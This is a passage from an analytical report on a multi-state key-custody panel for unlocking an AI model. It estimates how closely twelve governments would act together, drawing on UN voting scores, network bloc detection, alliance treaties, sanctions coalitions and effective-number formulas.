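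S rises sharply, while π and κ hardly move, because the extra yes votes raise the expected agreement as well as the observed agreement. Something similar happens with the real panel. Once consensus decisions are included, Russia agrees with the United States 80% of the time, for an S of 0.60. A reader who took that at face value would think the two were close partners.

It is debatable whether joining a consensus amounts to voting yes. A government may stay silent because of pressure from others, because it has traded its support for something else, or because it doesn't want to be seen losing. Häge and Hug reply that all of this can also lie behind a recorded yes. They add that consensus decisions are not all trivial, since the State Department began listing some of them as important in 1988, including one on the war in Afghanistan. Their reply seems fair, but a government that lets a text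 it dislikes pass by consensus gives up almost nothing if the text would pass anyway, whereas a key-holder's share might decide the outcome.

To test whether the choice affects conclusions, Häge and Hug re-estimated a model from a 2000 study by the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, which had found that countries that voted with the United States received more American aid. They built a new dataset that included consensus decisions, ran the model with different scores, and averaged the scores over five-year periods to match the original study. With Alesina and Dollar's own measure, the raw share of common votes, the link to aid was again positive and significant. With S and κ calculated from recorded votes alone, neither estimate was significant, and the one for S was negative. When consensus decisions were added, both estimates were positive, but only the one for κ was significant.

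The finding about American aid therefore holds with only one of the four new combinations. The matching finding about Japan holds with none of them, since voting with Japan no longer has a significant effect on a country's total aid. Häge and Hug conclude that there is very little evidence that Assembly votes affect aid. A designer should therefore calculate κ both with and without consensus decisions and distrust any pair whose score changes much between the two.

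The voting rule also affects how often states agree. In the Security Council, where five members hold vetoes, Russia agreed with the United States 70% of the time in 2024, and China 81%. The State Department attributes the higher agreement there to negotiation, since sponsors must water down a text until nobody will veto it. States asking a panel to unlock a model would presumably learn to water down their requests in the same way.

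### Finding blocs in a matrix of scores

The Assembly has too many pairs of states to compare by eye. In *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly*, Macon, Mucha and Porter (2010) treated voting blocs as communities in a network. They built a network for every session from 1946 to 2008 except the 1964 session, when the Assembly voted on only one resolution. Each state is a node, and the strength of the link between two states, Aᵢⱼ, is the number of non-unanimous resolutions on which they cast the same vote.

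A good grouping puts states together if their links are stronger than expected. If kᵢ is the sum of state i's links, and 2m is the sum of all the k's, the expected link between i and j is kᵢkⱼ/2m. The quality of a grouping, called its modularity, is

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m),

where the sum covers only states in the same group. A program moves states between groups until it can't raise Q any further. It may miss the best grouping, because there are far too many to check them all.

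The researcher chooses γ, the resolution setting. Suppose there are four states in two pairs. Partners agree on nine votes, and states from different pairs agree on six. Each state's links add up to 9 + 6 + 6 = 21, and the total across the four states is 84, so the expected link is 21 × 21/84 = 5.25. Two states belong together if their link is stronger than γ × 5.25. With these same votes, all four states form one bloc when γ is below 1.14, because even the links of six pass this test. They form two blocs when γ is between 1.14 and 1.71, and every state stands alone when γ is above 1.71.

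Larger networks break up similarly as γ rises, though less neatly. Onnela, Fenn and colleagues (2010), in *Taxonomies of networks from community structure*, recommend looking for plateaus, or ranges of γ over which the groups stay the same, because those groups tend to be robust.

Macon and colleagues examined three sessions this way and found in each a plateau with two large groups for γ between 0.8 and 1.

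- **Session 11 (1956)** split into East and West, and only five countries changed sides within the plateau. At higher settings the West shrank to a core of ten states, including Britain, France and South Africa but not the United States. The East broke into a Soviet group, which voted no on 43% of resolutions, and a group including India, Egypt and Indonesia that more often abstained.
- **Session 36 (1981)** also split into East and West. The stable Western group included the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, and the stable Eastern group consisted mostly of the Soviet Union and its allies.
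- **Session 58 (2003)** split into North and South. Only a Northern group, with the United States and its main allies in it, stayed together as the setting rose.

The North–South division was quite durable. In every session from 1991 to 2008, at the standard setting of γ = 1, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan were in the North, and China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates were in the South. Russia and South Africa were the only panel members not consistently on one side.

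The groups also depend on how the researcher builds the network. When Macon and colleagues gave extra weight to disagreements where one state voted yes and the other no, the United States dropped out of the stable Northern group in session 58, while its five allies on the panel stayed in. When they linked states to resolutions instead of to each other, Russia was in a group with the five allies, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were in another, and the United States was in neither.

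Kusari, Roy and Sengupta (2026) argue in *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering of Heterogeneous UNGA Voting* that reducing votes to scores between pairs of countries can lose information. They instead use each country's votes on individual resolutions, and add country data such as GDP per head. Adding these data may help to describe world politics, but it could also place two countries in the same bloc partly because they are similarly rich, which a custody designer would not want.

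*Data compression for fast dimension reduction and clustering of high-dimensional discrete data* (2026) compares two ways of clustering UN votes from 1946 to 2020. Both produce seven groups, but their groupings score only 0.38 for similarity, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. One group combines the United States, Israel and Iraq with a mainly African set of countries, which is hard to recognise as a political bloc.

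### How closely a formal group votes together

Analysts can measure the cohesion of an existing group, such as the European Union, without searching for blocs. The usual measure is the number of members who chose the most popular option, minus half of the remaining votes, all divided by the total. If 24 of 27 members vote yes and three abstain, cohesion is (24 − 1.5)/27, or 83%. If members split evenly among yes, no and abstain, cohesion is zero.

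According to the Wikipedia article *European Union and the United Nations*, the EU's voting cohesion rose from 86% in 1991–92 to 97% in 2002–03, while that of the whole UN rose from 70% to 78%. The EU's lead over the whole UN thus grew from 16 to 19 points, and this gap is more useful than the 97% figure alone. These figures are second-hand, but the general picture of the EU as a tight group fits other evidence.

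It is less clear that deeper integration made the group more cohesive. A 2013 study by Jin and Hosli found that cohesion increased after the Lisbon Treaty, which strengthened the EU's common foreign policy in 2009. The same calculation on more complete voting records, reported in the *Online Supplementary Material*, shows a barely noticeable increase.

EU members also sometimes vote differently from one another. In 2024, their agreement scores with the United States ranged from 58% for Cyprus to 77% for Hungary, whereas identical voting would have given them all the same score. France and Germany, the two EU members on the example panel, both scored 72%, but on resolutions about Israel France scored 13% and Germany 23%, so they must have voted differently at times. High cohesion also does not show whether the members share a view or are following an agreed line.

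### Choosing a measure for the panel

For a panel of twelve, κ on recorded votes is probably the best place to start. It needs few assumptions, gives a number for each pair, and works on a subset of votes, such as those on arms control. It is less suited to comparisons over time, because a change in the agenda can still move it. Ideal points are better for such comparisons, although they depend on repeated resolutions meaning the same thing each year. Häge and Hug note that similar assumptions almost never held when researchers tested them on the US Congress.

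Bloc detection is most useful for finding groups that nobody thought to look for. A designer should run it on the whole Assembly and then pick out the panel's members, because the expected strength of each link depends on every state in the network. The resulting groups are only candidate blocs, because their members may still decide separately.

The methods give similar results for most of the panel. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan are grouped together in all three of Macon and colleagues' networks for 2003, and are also the five closest to the United States in the 2024 scores. The United States and Russia are much harder to place. Counting agreements puts the United States with its allies, but giving more weight to direct clashes sets it apart. Russia joins the Europeans in one of the 2003 networks, yet has the panel's lowest score with the United States in 2024.

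The choice of measure can change whether France appears closer to Russia or to the United States. France's average ideal point appears to be nearer to Russia's, but the 2024 agreement scores place France nearer to the United States, even without a direct French–Russian comparison. France's disagreement with the United States was 0.28 and Russia's was 0.72, so France and Russia must have disagreed by at least 0.44. Their agreement was therefore at most about 56%, compared with 72% between France and the United States. Some of this conflict arises because the measures cover different years, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weighs more heavily in one year's votes than in a 25-year average. Until a designer has calculated both measures for the same recent years, it would be prudent to calculate coalition sizes twice, once with the United States inside the allied bloc and once with it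 outside.

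## Alliance treaties and sanctions coalitions as evidence of joint action

A government usually gives up very little by casting a General Assembly vote, so two states can vote alike for decades without either making a sacrifice for the other. Alliance treaties and sanctions coalitions are evidence of more demanding cooperation. In a treaty, states promise to act together, sometimes by going to war. In a sanctions coalition, they jointly refuse to trade with a target, and each loses business. Such sanctions are probably the closest recorded government behaviour to several key-holders withholding their shares together. Treaties and sanctions also help to place the United States, which some voting measures group with its allies and others place on its own.

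### What states promise each other

The most comprehensive dataset on military alliances is ATOP, short for Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions. Version 5.1 covers agreements that states signed between 1815 and 2018, according to QoG, a data service at the University of Gothenburg. RDocumentation's *add_atop_alliance*, a manual page for software that attaches ATOP to pairs of states, lists five kinds of promise:

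- **Defence:** to give active military support if somebody attacks a partner's sovereignty or territory. QoG notes that a promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all also qualifies.
- **Offence:** to give active military support in other circumstances, whatever the aim.
- **Neutrality:** to stay out of a partner's conflict with a third state and not to help the partner's adversary. A general promise not to join coalitions against the partner is too vague to count.
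- **Non-aggression:** not to fight each other.
- **Consultation:** to confer in a crisis that could lead to war.

The simplest way to code a tie between two key-holders is to record 1 if they have a defence or offence promise and 0 otherwise. UC Davis' *Alliance Networks* offers a file coded this way, and *Mixture Models and Networks* (2020) uses the same two promises to build a network of the alliances in force in 2016. Leaving out weaker promises makes sense because states often sign non-aggression pacts with neighbours they distrust. In their 2001 friendship treaty, for example, China and Russia promised not to attack each other and to consult, but they did not promise to fight for each other. A designer should still record neutrality promises separately, because a state that has promised not to help its partner's adversaries would find it awkward to join them in releasing a model against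 that partner's wishes.

Defense promises can also be one-sided. The 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan covers attacks on territory under Japanese administration, so it does not require Japan to help defend California. When estimating whether two states act together, it seems reasonable to count them as allied if either has promised to defend the other.

### Ties within the example panel

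Under this rule, the panel has about twelve ties among its 66 pairs. Ten are between the NATO members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada. The United States also has a tie with Japan and one with Brazil, the latter through the 1947 Rio Treaty for the defence of the Americas. China, Russia, India and South Africa have no defence treaty with any other state on the panel.

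A few pairs are debatable. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, counts the Organization of American States as another source of American defence commitments. If its charter qualifies, Canada and Brazil also count as a pair, since both are members. Britain and France each signed a defence accord with the United Arab Emirates in the 1990s, and whether those count depends on their wording. A designer would have to check each of these pairs against ATOP's codes.

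Allied pairs matter more than the network they form. Seven of the twelve states are connected through the United States, but treating all seven as a bloc would be a mistake because Japan and Brazil have not promised to defend each other. Counting treaties instead of pairs would also be a mistake, because one pair can share several. France and Germany have promised to defend each other through NATO, the European Union's mutual-assistance clause and the 2019 Aachen treaty.

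Treaties are slow to reflect political change. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) calculates that an alliance had almost a one-in-three chance of disappearing within five years before the Second World War, compared with about 5% since. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) distinguishes its own index of current diplomatic cooperation from ATOP's "persistent treaty stock". The American alliance with Brazil has lasted nearly eighty years, including periods when the two governments agreed on very little.

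Treaties also don't help much with the other 54 pairs, because pairs without an alliance all score zero, whether they are friendly or hostile. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) makes this objection to using alliances as a measure of preferences. India and Brazil score zero, and so do India and China, even though Indian and Chinese soldiers have killed each other on their shared border.

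### How often allies keep their promises

In the 1980s, two statistical studies found that states joined their allies' wars only 27% and 23% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that these studies often counted states as breaking promises they had never made. Some treaties apply only to a named adversary or region, and others don't require anybody to fight. The researchers compared what each state did with what its treaty required, in wars between 1816 and 1945, and found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

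In 2018, the political scientists Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this approach to 2003 and got a much lower figure. According to Storm, they found that states kept 50% of their commitments overall and 41.18% of those in defence pacts. Storm counts 102 occasions in their data when a war tested an alliance, 59 before 1945 and 43 afterwards. The 41.18% matches 42 kept promises out of 102, and the 13.95% that Storm also quotes for defence alliances matches 6 out of the 43 later cases. If the 13.95% does come from those later cases, the earlier rate was 36 out of 59, or 61%, and most of the fall happened after 1945.

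Several things could explain the gap between 74.5% and 41%. Leeds and colleagues include non-aggression pacts, which a state can honour by doing nothing. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a promise of help as kept only if the ally enters the war, which means contributing at least 1,000 troops or suffering at least 100 battle deaths. The US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply convoys during the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, but they still count this as a broken promise. The United States had also promised to defend both Honduras and El Salvador, so it could not have kept both promises when the two went to war in 1969.

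The later sample is also unusual. Only 19% of the alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test of this kind, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Alliances that deter attack never enter the data, while those that look unreliable may invite it. NATO has invoked its collective defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that case doesn't count because the attacker was not a state. Storm concludes that alliances may be more reliable than the recent figures suggest. This seems right for NATO, although we can't tell from the missing cases how much more reliable it is.

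The most recent estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is closer to the older one. It estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but a small number of closely related cases account for that result. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds that major powers and non-democracies are more likely to break alliance commitments, and the example panel has plenty of both.

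None of these percentages can be used as a correlation between two key-holders. A treaty's effect is the difference between how often an ally joined a war and how often a state without a treaty would have joined the same war, and the percentages give only the first. War also demands far more of a government than withholding a share, which requires no action, so allies that would hesitate to send troops might readily refuse a decryption request together.

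### Two records of sanctions

A designer can use two databases to study joint refusals. The more current is the *Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), whose fourth and latest release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It sorts sanctions into six types (trade, financial, travel, arms, military assistance and other) and records their aims and outcomes. One version lists cases and another lists pairs of states, which is more convenient for a panel.

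Each case in the database is roughly one official document or news report of a sanction, so five orders that a government issues over one dispute may count as five cases. The database also does not identify which industries a partial trade sanction covers, so a ban on luxury goods can look much the same as a ban on computer chips.

The other database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, or TIES, also includes threats. Its latest version, 4.0, covers 1945 to 2005, according to TIES's *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)*. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) reports 1,412 cases, 40% of which never went beyond a threat. Of the 576 cases that ended with a concession or a settlement, 262 ended before anybody imposed sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions would miss those cases, just as a list of wars would miss the wars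 that alliances deter.

TIES also groups several senders into one case if there is evidence that they coordinated or if they made identical demands. However, it lists at most five senders per case, and it often records the European Union as a single sender when the EU adopts a common policy, so France and Germany are not listed individually even though they are acting together. Almost half the cases are pure trade disputes, which a designer should probably leave out, since a dispute over steel tariffs has little to do with refusing somebody a dangerous technology.

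### Calculating joint participation

Suppose state i joined nᵢ sanctions cases, state j joined nⱼ, and they joined nᵢⱼ of them together. The joint-participation rate is

J = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ),

or the share of cases joined by at least one of the two that both joined. Cases that neither joined don't count.

Cases in which neither state imposed sanctions are left out because most states sanction nobody most of the time. Counting these cases would repeat the error Häge found when researchers applied the score S to alliances and treated two states' shared lack of an ally as agreement. The invented record below covers 100 sanctions cases. A and B are active and often act together, while C and D are nearly inactive and never act together.

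| Pair | Cases each joined | Joined together | Raw match | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 and 12 | 10 | 78% | 31% | 0.37 |
| C and D | 2 and 3 | 0 | 95% | 0% | −0.02 |

C and D look like the closer partners on the raw match, but the more distant ones on both J and the chance-corrected κ. J is easier to interpret, but κ is on the same scale as the κ for votes, so a designer could usefully report both.

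B acted alongside A in 10 of its 12 cases (83%), but A acted alongside B in only 10 of its 30 (33%). B may be following A as its patron, or it may care about fewer issues.

The designer needs to exclude Security Council sanctions, because they bind every UN member and taking part is not a choice, as well as any case in which one of the two states was the target. EU sanctions are harder to handle. They need unanimous agreement, after which every member must apply them, so France and Germany will have a J close to 1 in EU cases. This is real joint action, but it depends on EU law, and the two governments would be freer to differ if the EU had no say over their key shares.

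### The coalition against Russia

The largest recent test began in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Six of the panel's members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and Japan) imposed sanctions, and five (China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) did not. Yalcin and colleagues find that by the end of 2023 no state in Central or South America, Africa or the Middle East had joined the sanctions. Brazil imposed none even though it voted in the Assembly to condemn the invasion.

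Without Russia, the panel has 55 pairs of states. Both states joined in 15 pairs, only one joined in 30, and neither joined in 10. Those last 10 pairs are weak evidence of a second bloc, because India and South Africa, for example, may have decided separately and for different reasons to stay out.

The effects and scope of sanctions also varied among coalition members. The estimates by Yalcin and colleagues imply that after 2022 Russia's trade fell by about 36% with the United States, 23% with the EU, 16% with the United Kingdom and 11% with Japan, relative to its trade with states that imposed no sanctions. Canada's estimated fall was about 30%, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These differences do not necessarily reflect willingness, since a country that depends on Russian gas has less room to cut trade. Some EU members went further than the common policy. Poland, for example,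 banned Russian coal, while Spain, Portugal and Austria applied the EU's measures and added none of their own.

Russia's trade with India more than doubled relative to what the model would predict, and its trade with China rose by about 40%. The researchers urge caution about these figures, which nonetheless suggest an important difference between sanctions and shared keys. A state that stays out of a trade embargo can undo much of its effect by buying what the others refuse. On an 8-of-12 panel, once five key-holders withhold their shares, the other seven cannot make up for it. Some governments may refuse to join sanctions because they expect them to fail, and they might be more willing to withhold a share when doing so would decide the outcome.

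By 2026 the coalition had weakened, mainly because of the United States, its largest member. In July 2025 the EU and the United Kingdom announced that they would lower their price caps on Russian oil without the United States, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Dropping the Baton*. In March 2026, as the war on Iran drove up energy prices, the United States temporarily allowed purchases of Russian oil already at sea, first for India and then for other buyers. The leaders of Germany, Canada and Norway criticised the decision, according to Bloomberg's *US Allies Criticize Trump’s Move to Lift Russian Oil Sanctions* (2026). The waiver lapsed in April, and European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reported that full sanctions were back. But within days the United States had extended the waiver until May, according to Johnson's *US suspension of Russian sanctions undermines efforts to end war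 in Ukraine* (2026).

The other members also wavered somewhat. Chatham House's *Confusion over UK sanctions on Russia undermines a Western response* (2026) argues that a British measure in May damaged the effort to stay united. Euromaidan Press' *As Western unity cracks, Ukraine fights to keep Russia sanctions alive* describes how the EU, which had wanted to ban maritime services for Russian oil, made the ban conditional on agreement in the G7 group of rich democracies. S&P Global's *G7 leaders commit to tighten Russian oil, gas sanctions* (2026) reports that the G7's leaders promised more pressure on Russia in June but remained divided over the price cap and the maritime ban. The Kyiv School of Economics' *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026) is more forgiving, describing sanctions policy in the first half of the year as a balance between pressure on Russia and the need to protect energy supplies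 during the Iran war.

The Global Sanctions Data Base ends in 2023, so it contains none of this. Even an updated version might not record it, because a waiver suspends part of a sanction without ending it. A designer could instead code each measure separately (the price cap, the asset freezes, the maritime ban), which would show the United States disagreeing with Britain, France and Germany on oil while still agreeing with them on most other measures. But one disagreement about oil could then be counted as several independent ones.

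European states have also acted jointly without the United States. In 2025 the United Kingdom, France and Germany together triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran, and Britain and Canada then reimposed sanctions of their own, as described in REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues*. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, so it had no formal part in the decision, although it wanted the same outcome. This suggests that the three European members of the panel could form a bloc with or without the United States.

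### Denying China chipmaking machines

Export controls on advanced chips are more closely related to AI models. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The machine restrictions alone would have left a large gap, because Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron compete with American toolmakers, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

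The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and the Dutch controls on certain lithography machines followed in September. These dates were nine and eleven months after the US controls of October 2022, even though the three friendly governments had talked throughout. Key-holders could move much faster, since withholding a share needs no new regulation.

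It is hard to tell how far Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the policy and how far they gave in to US pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the US claims legal authority over some foreign products that depend on American technology. In October 2023 Washington used this authority to restrict two older ASML models, and in September 2024 the Dutch government brought them under its own licensing system. If the two allies acted because of such pressure, the correlation is real but might not hold for a decision on which Washington has less leverage.

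This case may fall outside the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers measures meant to punish a state, change its policies or respond to violations of international norms. The chip controls are mainly meant to deny China a capability. If so, a designer would have to add such cases by hand. For this panel, the episode counts once, for the United States and Japan, because the Netherlands is not a member.

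### Combining the sources

Votes, treaties and sanctions often reflect the same underlying relationship. The table shows how the panel's members align with the United States on all three.

| Key-holders | Defence treaty with the US | Voted with the US, 2024 | Sanctioned Russia, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada, France, Germany, Japan | Yes | 66–77% | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes (1947) | 36% | No |
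| India, South Africa, UAE, China | No | 32–40% | No |
| Russia | No | 28% | Target |

The three columns divide the panel in the same way, except for Brazil. Adding up scores from all three would therefore count the close relationship between the United States and the United Kingdom three times. Yalcin and colleagues note that countries such as Canada and Japan, which joined the sanctions, have long-standing alliances with the United States.

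The designer can avoid this by using votes and treaties to predict joint participation in sanctions, which is the closest of the three to withholding shares together. The designer calculates J for every pair of states in the world that has joined enough cases, then checks how much a treaty adds for pairs with similar voting records. Suppose, with invented figures, that J averages 45% for allies and 10% for others across all pairs, but 45% for allies and 35% for others among pairs whose voting κ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that range, the treaty adds 10 points to what the votes predict, compared with the 35-point gap across all pairs. A regression with both predictors makes this comparison for all levels of κ at once.

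The estimate will look more precise than it is, because a coalition of 35 states creates 595 joint pairs in a single week, all from one event. The designer should therefore leave out one whole coalition at a time, starting with the one against Russia, and check whether the results change much.

*Multiplex Communities and the Emergence of International Conflict* (2018) instead keeps the sources separate. It treats bilateral cooperation agreements as a strong signal and UN votes and speeches as a weak one, and puts each kind in its own layers of a network. This preserves disagreements between sources that a single score would hide, but a custody designer still needs one number for each pair of states.

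When the sources conflict, recent and costly behaviour should usually count for more than an old treaty. Brazil's voting record and its refusal to sanction Russia are better guides to its likely decisions than its treaty with the United States, so it belongs outside the allied bloc. The United States is harder to place. Its treaties and 2022 sanctions put it firmly with the allies, but its 2025 votes and 2026 oil waivers do not. An average of the two would describe neither situation, which is another reason to calculate coalition sizes both ways.

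China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates often vote alike, but they have no defence treaties with each other and have rarely joined in a refusal that hurt their own interests. The lack of treaties and joint refusals is weak evidence against a bloc, since these governments seldom use sanctions outside the UN. Any estimate of their correlation therefore has to rest mostly on their votes, with a wide range around it.

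The right weighting of treaties and sanctions also depends on which failure the designer is worried about. Sanctions are most relevant to joint refusal. They are little evidence of whether eight states would use a key together against the wishes of the other four, because a joint release means sharing something valuable instead of denying it. Defence and offence treaties are probably a better guide to joint release, particularly if the likely motive is military.

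## Turning alignment into an effective number of key-holders

Votes, treaties and sanctions show which states tend to act together. To calculate an effective number of key-holders from this evidence, a designer needs a numerical correlation for each of the panel's 66 pairs of states, and a way to summarise those correlations in a single number. Both steps depend on assumptions about the kind of request the panel will receive.

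### From distance to correlation

If we leave out the random part of the voting model, each state's ideal point fully determines its vote. Each proposal then has one cutpoint on the line, with states on one side voting yes and states on the other voting no. Poole (2001), in *Proof that if Voting is Perfect in One Dimension*, points out that two such voters disagree only when the cutpoint lies between them. Which side votes yes doesn't affect whether they agree.

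Suppose that cutpoints are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and two states within this range are a distance d apart. A given cutpoint falls between them with probability d/4, so they agree with probability 1 − d/4.

A correlation also depends on how often each state says yes. Suppose proposals are equally likely to favour either end of the line. Then every state says yes half the time, wherever it stands. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, each vote has a variance of 1/4. Both states say yes in half of the cases where they agree, which has probability 1/2 − d/8. Subtracting the 1/4 that we would expect from independent states gives a covariance of 1/4 − d/8, and dividing by the variance gives

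ρ = 1 − d/2.

States one unit apart agree 75% of the time and have a correlation, ρ, of 0.5. States two units apart agree 50% of the time, the same as chance, and ρ is 0. Beyond two units, ρ is negative.

Here ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, which is the score S from the section on agreement scores. S is therefore a correct correlation in the one case where its coin-toss assumption holds.

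The formula gives odd results for the example panel. The United States' average position, 2.24, is beyond the last cutpoint, so the formula counts it as 2. Russia's is about 0.07, so the distance is 1.93 and the correlation is 0.03. The two countries therefore look unrelated on a 25-year average, although their S of −0.44 for 2024 makes them look like opponents. The gap comes partly from the different periods and partly from the assumed range of cutpoints.

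Real agendas don't spread cutpoints evenly either. Voteview's *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting* gives an example with six legislators in a row. If each of the five gaps between them has one cutpoint, each pair of neighbours agrees 80% of the time. If the first gap has four cutpoints instead, the first two legislators agree only 50% of the time and other neighbours agree 87.5% of the time, though nobody's views have changed. If the requests to a custody panel mostly concerned one dispute, such as military use, the states on either side of that dispute would be less correlated than their general positions imply.

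Random departures from a state's position pull the correlation towards zero. Under the balanced agenda, if each state independently votes against its position one time in ten, ρ falls to 64% of its original value, so 0.5 becomes 0.32. A patron's instructions can raise the correlation by making two states vote alike even when their positions are far apart.

A designer who starts from raw votes instead of positions can calculate ρ directly. Abstentions should count as refusals, because a key-holder that abstains has withheld its share. The ordinary correlation coefficient is also safer than κ, the chance-corrected agreement score. Suppose state A refuses 30% of requests and B refuses 10%, always in cases where A refuses too. Then κ is 0.41 but ρ is 0.51. Kohli (2026) avoids κ in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, because κ mixes how often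 each judge errs with how strongly their errors are linked.

### When every proposal leans the same way

Requests to a custody panel might not be balanced. If an American company trained the model and American agencies want to use it, most requests may appeal to states near the American end of the line. In the extreme case, a state at x consents whenever the cutpoint is below x, which has probability (x + 2)/4. Take two states, with a the lower position and b the higher. Whenever a consents, b does too, and the correlation becomes

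ρ = √[(2 + a)(2 − b) / ((2 + b)(2 − a))].

Agreement is still 1 − d/4, but the correlation now depends on where the two states stand as well as on the distance between them:

| Positions | Agreement | ρ, balanced proposals | ρ, all leaning one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 and 1.9 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 25% | −0.50 | 0.14 |

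The last column has no negative values, because a reluctant state never consents to a proposal that a more willing state refuses. Intermediate cases fall in between. For example, if 80% of proposals lean towards the upper end, the states at −1 and 1 have a correlation of 0.10.

The states are less independent in this case than the modest correlations suggest. If the twelve states always fall in the same order of willingness, an 8-of-12 panel unlocks the model exactly when the eighth most willing state agrees, so one government decides every request. A designer should therefore list plausible requests, note which states each would appeal to, and calculate ρ for that list instead of assuming a balanced one.

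### Kish's number

The best-known effective number comes from survey research. Ten people from one village tend to give similar answers, so interviewing them tells you less about a country than interviewing ten people from ten villages. According to a survey handbook from the UN Statistics Division, the statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate from the actual sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size.

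For a panel, the estimate is the share of states that refuse. Suppose each of n states refuses with probability p, so that one decision has variance p(1 − p), and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total number of refusals is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share:

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A panel of N independent states would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The two are equal when

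N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives the correction from a model in which people in the same cluster are correlated and people in different clusters are not. The formula above treats the whole panel as a single cluster. If the correlation differs between pairs of states, the average of all 66 correlations can replace ρ, provided the states refuse about equally often.

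For 12 states with ρ = 0.3, the effective number of key-holders is 12/4.3, or 2.8. Adding states raises it very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated judgments match a given number of independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, it takes 21 states to match three independent states, and no number of them can match four.

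Researchers who study panels of AI judges have found that the effective number approaches this ceiling quickly. Kohli had nine models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions and measured an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. By Kish's formula, the nine are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the last four added only 0.22 to that number. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

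### The participation ratio

Kish's number uses only the average correlation. The participation ratio uses the whole table of correlations, which for the example panel has 12 rows and 12 columns, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λ₁₂, divide the panel's variation among separate patterns. One pattern might be that all twelve states move together, and another that the allies move one way while the rest move the other way. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one pattern, and together they add up to n. The participation ratio is

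(Σλ)²/Σλ².

If one pattern accounts for everything, the ratio is 1. If all patterns are equally important, it is n.

A designer can calculate it without finding the eigenvalues. As *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* sets out for recordings of neurons, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is the sum of all the squared entries in the table. With equal correlations, there are n ones and n(n − 1) entries of ρ², so the ratio is

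n²/(n + n(n − 1)ρ²) = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

For 12 states at ρ = 0.3, this gives 12/1.99, or 6.0, more than twice Kish's number. The only difference is that this formula squares the correlation, which reduces 0.3 to 0.09.

*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for unequal correlations. When all the variances are equal, ρ² becomes the squared average of the correlations plus their squared standard deviation. A panel whose correlations average zero can therefore have a low participation ratio if some pairs are closely aligned and others are opposed.

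Several other measures start from the eigenvalues, so an "effective number" reported by software can be ambiguous if the measure isn't named. Kohli divides n by the largest eigenvalue, which again gives 2.8 for our 12 states. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes an entropy-based version that is never lower than the participation ratio. That version gives 8.9 for the same panel.

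### Counting blocs by size

Political scientists had a similar problem with counting parties. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *“Effective” Number of Parties*, wanted a number that reflects the parties' relative sizes, since people already spoke loosely of "two-and-a-half-party" systems. If bloc k holds a share sₖ of the panel's keys, their measure is

N = 1/Σsₖ².

If we pick a key at random, put it back, and pick again, the chance that both picks belong to the same bloc is Σsₖ². With N blocs of equal size, that chance would be 1/N, so N = 1/Σsₖ² is the number of equal blocs that would give the same chance. For example, two blocs with nine and three members have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so N = 1/0.625 = 1.6.

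Trinity College Dublin's guide to the measure warns against using it as a stand-in for the actual number of parties. The same warning applies to blocs, because an effective number of 2.0 can come from two equal blocs or from one large bloc and several single states.

### When the three numbers agree

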